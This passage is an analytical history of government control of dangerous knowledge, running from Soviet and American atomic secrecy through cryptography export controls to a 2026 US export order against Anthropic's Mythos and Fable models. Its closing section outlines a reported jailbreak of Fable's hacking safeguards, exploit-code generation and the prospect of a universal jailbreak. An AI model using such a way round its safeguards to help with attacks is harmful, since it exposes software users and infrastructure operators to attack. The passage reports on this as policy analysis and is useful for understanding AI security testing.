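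| 13 | Beria to direct all foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs |

Groves could get priority only for individual orders, whereas Beria's committee, which included the head of state planning, decided what it needed and the planners had to find it. Clause 11 also kept the project secret from most of the Soviet government and formally banned questions about it. Groves similarly kept his project secret from Congress, but without a formal ban on questions.

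This arrangement was fast, but few people could tell Stalin if it was going wrong. Beria controlled the programme, the intelligence about the American programme and the police who watched the Soviet scientists. Kapitsa did write to Stalin in late 1945, comparing Beria to a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score, and Kapitsa was out of the project by the middle of 1946.

At a meeting in January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods, according to *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1946). Stalin promised the scientists country houses and cars, though someone at the meeting wondered whether several of them were working for the good of the country.

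According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were involved in the Soviet programme in 1951, almost five times the peak workforce of the American contractors. About half of them mined or searched for uranium, 200,000 of those in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany. The American programme had spent only 5 per cent of its budget on raw materials. By the end of the war the Americans and British controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, which probably forced the Soviet Union to use a great deal of extra labour. The Soviet programme was able to continue because prospectors found more uranium once they had a reason to look.

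### Closed cities and prison labour

Kurchatov's wartime laboratory in Moscow was a poorly kept secret. Ord recounts that the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov got lost on his first visit and asked some children the way. One told him that the laboratory was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb.

After the war the government moved the most sensitive work to closed cities. The bomb designers went to Sarov, a small monastery town some 400 kilometres east of Moscow, which the government fenced off and removed from maps. Residents needed permission to leave. Khariton ran the laboratory there from 1946, but the public did not learn of his role until the 1980s. Oak Ridge had also been left off official maps, but Sarov remained closed after the Cold War ended. Beria also had a representative at each plant, who acted as a kind of deputy director. One of them told Khariton at a banquet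 that he would be amazed how many letters came in denouncing him.

Prisoners mined uranium in Central Asia and constructed the building for the first plutonium reactor, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. The New York Review of Books quotes Holloway's finding that very few of the prisoners in the mines went free, even after completing their sentences. The authorities presumably feared that freed prisoners would talk. Groves could only ask departing construction workers to keep quiet, whereas the Soviet police state could keep its workers locked up, which caused them terrible suffering.

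### Checking scientists against stolen answers

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the espionage. In meetings he presented promising lines of research from the stolen intelligence as his own ideas, and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Some physicists believed that a second, hidden Soviet group was working on the same problems. Many learned the truth only around the end of the Soviet Union, and some found it painful.

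The physicists still had to repeat much of the work, because Kurchatov and Khariton could not be sure that the stolen information was right. This took time, but it also let Kurchatov check the spies and the physicists against each other. If physicists who had never seen the American figures got the same answer, both groups were probably reliable.

Withholding intelligence from some scientists helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American design, and the Soviet government set up two groups to study such a weapon. Zeldovich's group saw the intelligence, but Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. The American design proved unworkable. Tamm's group concluded that the design Zeldovich's group had worked out would also fail, and Sakharov devised a different one that worked.

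Beria could not understand the physics and distrusted the physicists. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could know it was really running. When Alexandrov later showed him some plutonium and pointed out that it was warm, Beria replied that somebody might have heated it.

Kurchatov and Khariton chose to copy the American plutonium design for the first bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. A copy was also safer for people who believed they might be shot if the test failed. The Wilson Center's *USSR Council of Ministers Resolution No. 1286-525ss/op* (1946), an order issued that June, covers two weapons code-named RDS-1 and RDS-2. RDS-1 was the equivalent of the bomb exploded in New Mexico, and RDS-2 of the one exploded over Hiroshima.

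### The test, and how Washington found out

The Soviet Union exploded its copy of the American bomb near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949, with a force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Beria had stationed a physicist several kilometres away to watch. The physicist had seen the American tests in the Pacific in 1946, and Beria drove over afterwards to ask him whether this one had looked the same.

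Moscow did not announce the test. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on filter papers. Chemists found fresh fission products in it. These decay at different known rates, so the chemists could estimate the date of the explosion from their proportions. A panel under Vannevar Bush agreed that it had been a bomb, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so Americans were shocked at how quickly the Soviet Union had succeeded. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, so he was about two years late by his own schedule.

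### Warning and proof as triggers

Britain and the United States committed themselves to a bomb on a warning alone. Stalin had the same warning in 1941 and far better evidence by the summer of 1945, but he mobilised only after Hiroshima. One possible explanation is that he needed proof that a bomb would work.

By August 1945, the end of the war was also freeing workers and factories. This can't be the whole explanation, since Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 people after Germany surrendered in May. Hiroshima had also made a bomb more valuable to Stalin. Holloway argues that Stalin feared American pressure over the post-war settlement more than an immediate attack, which gave him a strong motive to end the American monopoly.

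Hiroshima was also evidence no enemy could have faked. I think this matters more than whether the evidence amounted to proof, and the Soviet response to the hydrogen bomb supports this view. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with one in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing, partly because he was busy with the first atomic test. At the end of January 1950, Truman publicly announced that the United States would develop the weapon, although nobody had yet shown that it would work. Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them within about four weeks.

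A demonstration that a rival can't measure may have much less effect. In November 1952 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device with a yield equal to 10 million tons of TNT. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Soviet officials were not sure what kind of explosion it was, did not know how powerful it was and paid it fairly little attention.

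## Peacetime control of knowledge outside government: nuclear data and cryptography, 1945 to 1999

By the time the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American law had treated almost all new information about atomic energy as secret for three years. Wartime secrecy had rested mainly on Army regulations and on agreements that people signed when they joined the project. These did not bind a physicist who had never worked for the government and discovered something dangerous independently. Congress passed two laws that covered such people, one on atomic energy and one on patents.

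### Sorting the wartime secrets

In November 1945 Groves asked Richard Tolman, a Caltech scientist who advised him, to work out what the Army could safely publish. Tolman's Committee on Declassification included Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. The wartime rules had treated information as either dangerous or harmless, but Wellerstein writes that the committee recognised degrees of danger. It sorted the project's work into topics to release immediately, topics whose release would probably help the country in the long run, and topics to keep secret.

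Its members doubted that hiding scientific information could protect the country for long. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, they saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would weaken the United States "disastrously" after perhaps twenty. How much to hide therefore depended on when the next war would come, which they had no special ability to predict.

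The committee also favoured releasing anything that others could easily find out by theory or a small experiment. The Smyth Report's editors had used a more exact version of this test. They asked whether fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover a fact within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. This is a useful question because it estimates how long a secret will last. (A hostile government could assign far more than fifteen people, so the test erred towards secrecy.)

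In August 1946 four senior scientists who reviewed documents under the new system told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". The reviewers had released about 500 documents by the end of the year. Many outside scientists dismissed this as insignificant, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*.

### Restricted Data

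Congress was more cautious. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to draw a line between the two, and early in 1946 they learned that Soviet spies had been collecting atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. The law they finally passed restricted nearly all information about atomic energy.

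The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb in a reasonable time. Nobody could sell or export mined uranium ore without a licence. The Act also cancelled patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing their materials, with compensation for the owners.

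The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the materials for them, and using those materials to generate power, except what the Commission chose to release. Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, so officials call it "born classified". The reasoning was that a new discovery might be too dangerous to leave unprotected until somebody classified it.

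Quist points out that private researchers could create Restricted Data but not be allowed to possess it, because they lacked a clearance. The Act did not stop the research, but it restricted whom they could tell. Anyone who passed on such data with reason to believe it would help a foreign country could go to prison for ten years. If a jury found that the person intended to injure the United States, it could recommend the death penalty.

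The new law also ended most of the atomic exchange with Britain. Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944 that the two countries' collaboration would continue after the war, but they had kept the promise so secret that hardly anyone in Congress knew about it. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947.

For years the Commission restricted private publishing and research without going to court. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, and all four did. The companies were working under permits from the Commission, which would also have decided whether they could use the machines.

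Congress relaxed the controls in 1954, largely because American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. Under the old law, the Commission could release information only if doing so would not adversely affect national security, which was hard to prove. The new law allowed releases that carried no "undue risk". Companies could also apply for access to Restricted Data for their own business, though their staff still needed clearances.

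### Patent secrecy in peacetime

The wartime secrecy orders on patents would have ended automatically once the United States made peace with Japan. According to Nestor (2026), *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, this deadline was approaching when Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which made the system permanent.

The Patent Office screens applications against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is classified, but the 1971 edition included chemical weapons, solar cells and inflatable boats. The office sends matching applications to a defence agency. If the agency's head decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025).

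As during the war, a secrecy order holds up the patent and requires the inventor, and anyone else who knows about the invention, to keep it secret. An inventor who breaks the order can be fined or imprisoned and can lose the patent. The mildest type of order mainly restricts exports and still allows some business use of the invention, while a stricter type requires people to handle the application like any other classified document.

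Each order lasts a year, and an agency can renew it any number of times. During a national emergency, orders stay in force without renewal until six months after the emergency ends, according to the text in FindLaw's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. The emergency Truman declared over the Korean War in December 1950 did not formally end until 1978, so for nearly three decades agencies did not have to justify old orders every year.

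The number of secrecy orders in force fell below 800 after the mass cancellation of November 1945, but has since grown to more than eight times that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 at the end of September 2024. Agencies had imposed 356 new orders in a year, almost three times as many as the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, gives the latest figure as 6,543, for the 2025 fiscal year.

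Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government funded or made itself. Only 18 of the new orders in 2025 applied to private inventors with no government connection, and none did in 2024. These inventors have little chance of compensation, and a 1980 congressional report called their right to it "more illusory than real". In 2015 the government paid two inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, $63,000 to settle a lawsuit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The settlement also let the government avoid a ruling on whether such orders violate the constitutional right to free speech.

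### The Progressive case

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland, who had no security clearance, had worked out from unclassified sources and interviews how an atomic bomb sets off the much larger explosion of a hydrogen bomb. He wanted to show that secrecy mostly kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The government said the article contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it, but the editors refused.

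On 9 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from communicating any Restricted Data in the article, and later that month he issued a longer injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). American courts almost never stop a publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the Pentagon Papers were historical and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically covered what Morland had written.

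Warren also weighed the risk of wrongly stopping the magazine, which would seriously infringe its rights, against that of wrongly allowing publication, which might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

The weakness in this argument is that it compares the worst outcomes but leaves out how much the injunction would change their probability. If the worst outcome is bad enough, the same reasoning would justify suppressing almost any article about weapons. Warren did have expert witnesses who thought the article would help other countries, but others testified that its contents were common knowledge among scientists. According to EBSCO, the experts agreed that the article was accurate and disagreed only about the harm it could do.

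Their agreement was a problem for the government. Readers who saw Morland's theory in a small magazine could not have known whether it was right, but a lawsuit to suppress it as Restricted Data strongly suggested that it was. The case also encouraged other people to look for the secret. On the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, one of them found a weapons report that the government had released by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in weapons, wrote his own account in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers.

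A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government can enforce the Restricted Data rules against someone who never had access to official secrets.

The government has since used this power cautiously. Under a 1998 rule, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can decide that privately created information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, covered a laser method of enriching uranium.

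### What GCHQ found and kept to itself

Cryptography, the science of secret codes, had long been largely a government speciality. In the 1970s banks and other businesses began to send valuable information between computers, so they needed strong codes too.

The main obstacle was delivering the keys. In a traditional code, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so somebody has to get it safely to both beforehand. If every pair in a group of 1,000 people needs its own key, the group needs 499,500 keys. Couriers can deliver keys for an army, but not for strangers who want to do business by computer.

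James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency. In 1970 he proposed a way round the problem, in which the receiver publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps a different key for decrypting them. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. A toy version works like this:

1. The receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 and the number 3.
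2. To send the message 4, the sender calculates $4^3 = 64$, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31.
3. The receiver calculates $31^7$, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is the original message.

Her secret number is 7. It works because $3 \times 7 = 21$, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can find the 7. In the 1970s, nobody knew a practical way to split the product of two primes that were each a hundred digits long.

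GCHQ told the NSA, its American counterpart, and otherwise kept the discovery secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the idea of public keys. They also published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, which Malcolm Williamson had already found at GCHQ. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. None of them knew about the British work.

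GCHQ was six years ahead on the basic idea and about four on the practical method, but did little with either. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British did not see their method as a solution to the key-distribution problem, and that they never thought of digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. He may be unfair about the keys, since O'Reilly reports that GCHQ's later account gives the same motive as Diffie and Hellman's. But *So who invented public key encryption?* (Asecuritysite, 2019) recounts that when Diffie visited Ellis years later, Ellis told him "you people made much more of it than we did". GCHQ admitted the discovery in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

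The secrecy gained Britain little. It did not slow the Americans, because the idea needed no equipment and they had their own reasons to look for it. It also kept the people who found the method first from meeting customers who might have shown them what it was good for.

### Letters, orders and voluntary review

The NSA now faced academics who published on cryptography and did not work for the agency. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers about a conference it was planning at Cornell University. He warned that presenting papers on cryptography to an audience that included foreigners could break arms export rules, which also covered technical data about codes. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and a Senate committee later found that the NSA had not prompted the letter.

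The letter alarmed Stanford's lawyers. Two of Hellman's students were due to present papers, but the university thought it could defend a professor in court more easily than a student, so Hellman presented them himself with the students standing beside him. Nobody was prosecuted. The following May, the Justice Department's lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing was unconstitutional, but the rules stayed in force for another two decades.

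In April 1978 the government used a stronger power, the secrecy order. At the NSA's request, it issued one to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The order barred him from discussing his research, even though the government had funded it openly through the National Science Foundation. That spring a group of private inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a telephone scrambler. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew his order in June. The Seattle inventors went to the press and got theirs lifted a few months later.

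Secrecy orders work best on inventors who do not object. Davida was well placed to object because he had tenure, his university's support and colleagues who already knew his work. An order also requires a patent application, so the Patent Office cannot use one to stop researchers who only publish papers, which is how most of the new cryptography appeared.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. He suggested that cryptography might need a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but also asked universities for talks. The American Council on Education set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, an advisory committee could hear disputes, and the author could publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even a voluntary system would discourage research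 that banks and ordinary citizens needed to protect their data.

Many researchers sent in papers, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. The scheme resembled Gregory Breit's review of fission papers in 1940, but Breit had the journals' cooperation and the urgency of a war in Europe. The NSA was asking people who could see a market for their work to cooperate indefinitely in peacetime, and the scheme gradually fell out of use.

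### Export controls and the Bernstein rulings

Through the 1980s and 1990s, the government's most effective control was on exports. Encryption software was legally a munition, and companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 they could fairly easily export programs with 40-bit keys, which have $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one such key in eight days by trying values on about 120 workstations and two larger computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that American customers could buy would have taken $2^{88}$ times as long to break this way.

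The rules applied only to exports, but they also weakened security at home. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so some sold the weak one everywhere. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold hundreds of their own encryption products.

Free software was even harder to control. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's code as a book, took it to Europe and scanned it. By then people were also wearing T-shirts printed with a working RSA program a few lines long.

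Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption method he had devised. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the following year that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is protected speech. She then struck down the licensing scheme as an unconstitutional restraint on publication. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one, chiefly because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and applicants could not get a prompt review by a judge.

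The government announced in September 1999 that it would abandon most of the controls. New rules in January 2000 allowed companies to export strong encryption to most customers after a single review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government. The appeals court had meanwhile withdrawn its decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

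Companies probably did more than Bernstein's lawsuit to get the controls relaxed. American software firms had complained for years about lost sales, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The courts had also disagreed, since a judge in Ohio had upheld the controls in a similar case. Bernstein's lawsuit did make delay riskier for the government, which could have lost its licensing powers altogether if the larger panel had ruled against it.

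### Why one set of controls lasted longer

Much of the difference comes from the physical materials. After Morland's article appeared, a country that wanted a hydrogen bomb still needed an atomic bomb to set it off, and therefore enriched uranium or plutonium, so the government could still control the weapon after losing control of its description. Somebody who learns a good encryption method needs only a computer to use it, so the government had almost no way to control encryption except by controlling the knowledge.

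A secret can last longer when fewer experts are working on the same problem. In 1974 IBM researchers working on a new encryption standard discovered a powerful way of attacking codes, now called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew the method and asked IBM to keep it secret, and academics did not publish it until 1990. GCHQ's secret lasted a much shorter time, probably because anyone who wanted to connect strangers by computer could see the need for public keys, whereas few people outside government were attacking codes like IBM's in 1974.

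Business demand led Congress to loosen the nuclear rules in 1954 and officials to loosen the encryption rules in 1999, but the results differed because encryption left much less room for compromise. The government could let power companies run reactors while keeping bomb designs secret, since it could supply the fuel and inspect the plants. Software companies, however, wanted to sell strong encryption, the same technology the NSA wanted to keep from foreign governments.

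The effect of free speech law was less certain, because neither Morland nor Bernstein obtained a final ruling from a higher court. Both won in practice when the government gave up, but it did so without a definitive defeat. Its power over Restricted Data remained in law and could still deter people who might not want to spend months or years in court.

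## Governments and frontier AI in 2025 and 2026: testing, export orders and classified thresholds

The United States gave up most of its controls on encryption in 2000 but kept its export licensing system for other sensitive technology. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied that system to two AI models made by the American company Anthropic, which then had to switch them off for every customer worldwide. The department withdrew the order after 18 days. Most of the American response that year relied on voluntary agreements with companies, but after June the companies knew they could face similar orders if they did not cooperate.

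### A warning from the manufacturer

Anthropic already had a working model when it gave its warning, whereas Szilard, Frisch and Peierls had warned their governments about a weapon that nobody had built. In *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

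Anthropic gave the model to 11 large organisations, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools. For many flaws that nobody had fixed yet, it published a cryptographic hash of the details. This is a short code calculated from a document, which reveals nothing about the contents but lets the author prove later that the document existed. (Gregory Breit's scheme of 1940 did a similar job for fission papers.)

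A company that calls its own product dangerously capable is also advertising it, so officials had good reason to run their own tests. According to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was reportedly testing the model by late April, and the NSA was using it. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the country's main civilian cyber defence agency, which helps to protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, had received only a briefing. Anthropic, a private company, chose who got access to Mythos, much as General Groves had decided who needed to know about the bomb, and for whatever reason it left CISA out.

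American intelligence agencies also joined Anthropic in testing Mythos on some of the government's most secure computer systems. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and said the head of the NSA had told him this. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the testers had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time (*Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, SecurityWeek).

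The official's version is more precise, but officials have reasons to play down weaknesses in classified systems, and the NSA declined to comment. Even this modest version is worrying, and it is better evidence than Roosevelt had before he approved the bomb factories, because the testers used the finished technology on real targets.

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements earlier. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that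 the earlier agreements made no provision for informing the public of the results.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While the NSA was using Mythos, its parent department, the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War), was arguing in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security. The Pentagon had been one of Anthropic's most important customers. In its complaint, which the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026) reposted, Anthropic described Claude as the only frontier model on the department's classified systems.

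Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to supply a version without the safeguards that prevented these uses. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He called these threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

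The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, much as Groves could with a AAA rating. It is far less clear that the government can use the Act to make a company produce something it has never agreed to sell. General Electric already made the equipment Groves wanted, so he was only moving his order up the queue.

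The Pentagon carried out the first threat, the supply-chain designation, which barred the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in March, calling the government's actions retaliation. In April, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the case was ongoing and that one source said Mythos was being used more widely within the department.

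This makes it hard to read the designation simply as a judgment about security. The Pentagon was reasonably worried about depending on a single supplier that could set conditions on how soldiers used its product, but the usual remedy is to find more suppliers. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

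### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that it was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. The provisions on frontier models take up about a page in the Federal Register's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, and to choose the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and realistic questions might reveal real weaknesses in American systems. The section covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in some other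 way, such as by helping somebody make a biological weapon, would not qualify.

The same clause gives the final decision on each model to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres with government contracts assess the models, and names MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the successor to the wartime Radiation Laboratory, as one candidate. This seems a good idea. These centres already hold secrets, have the technical staff and do not depend on money from AI developers, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

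Section 3(b) asks the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development would count as covered. They can also let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end before the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order links trusted partners to secure innovation and critical infrastructure but does not define them further. Early access could be valuable, because a bank or software company can use it to repair flaws in its own systems before its competitors know about them.

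Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Trump declined to create such controls in this order but did not forbid them, and his Commerce Department found another legal basis ten days later.

The order also came without new money. Section 2(d) told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share and prioritise software flaws, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for it. The White House launched the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July. The clearinghouse relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire at the end of September unless Congress renewed it.

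The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the order, aims mainly to speed up the government's own use of AI. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that their staff could quickly get the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also required officials to plan high-security computing centres and start recruiting a reserve of outside AI experts.

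Other parts of the memorandum look like a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, unless a department head grants a waiver of up to a year.

The memorandum also tells the intelligence agencies to make foreign AI a priority for collection and analysis. In this respect the government acted sooner than it did during the Manhattan Project, when Groves appointed a group to study the German bomb project only once his own plants were well under construction.

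### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most requests to do with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of approved organisations.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring it from letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model without a case-specific licence. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, some of whom had presumably helped to build the models. British security rules had similarly kept Frisch and Peierls off the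 committee assessing their own idea.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the government gave the company ninety minutes. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm warned clients that checking who logged in was not enough to separate users by nationality, because a company's internal software may automatically send requests to a model on behalf of foreign staff.

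#### What each side said

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He gave no details of how that might happen. Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and its story appears in iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company had learned in conversation that officials believed somebody had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow method, essentially asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. It called the order a misunderstanding. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through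 a transparent process set out in law.

The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the attack code, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

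Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the test was the right one to run, because an export control can only keep a capability from China if China doesn't already have it. A Chinese model could do everything in the Amazon report. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives sided with Anthropic, telling the government in an open letter that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the ban was taking tools away from defenders.

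The government had a better argument than the Amazon report. Fable's safety depended on its safeguards, because without them it had all the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. A small flaw in the safeguards might therefore have justified a pause while officials looked for a larger one. But this danger was already known when Fable came out on 9 June. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable with the government before the release and received the government's approval to deploy it.

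Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a congresswoman asked him about a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the story, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, did not have to approve the letter.

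The public still does not know what CAISI concluded before 12 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers rated the safeguards more highly than the order implied.

#### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it could restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 American companies and agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the permission also covered those organisations' foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Four days later Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions, writing on X: "The controls in the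 June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic confirmed this the same day and restored Fable on 1 July.

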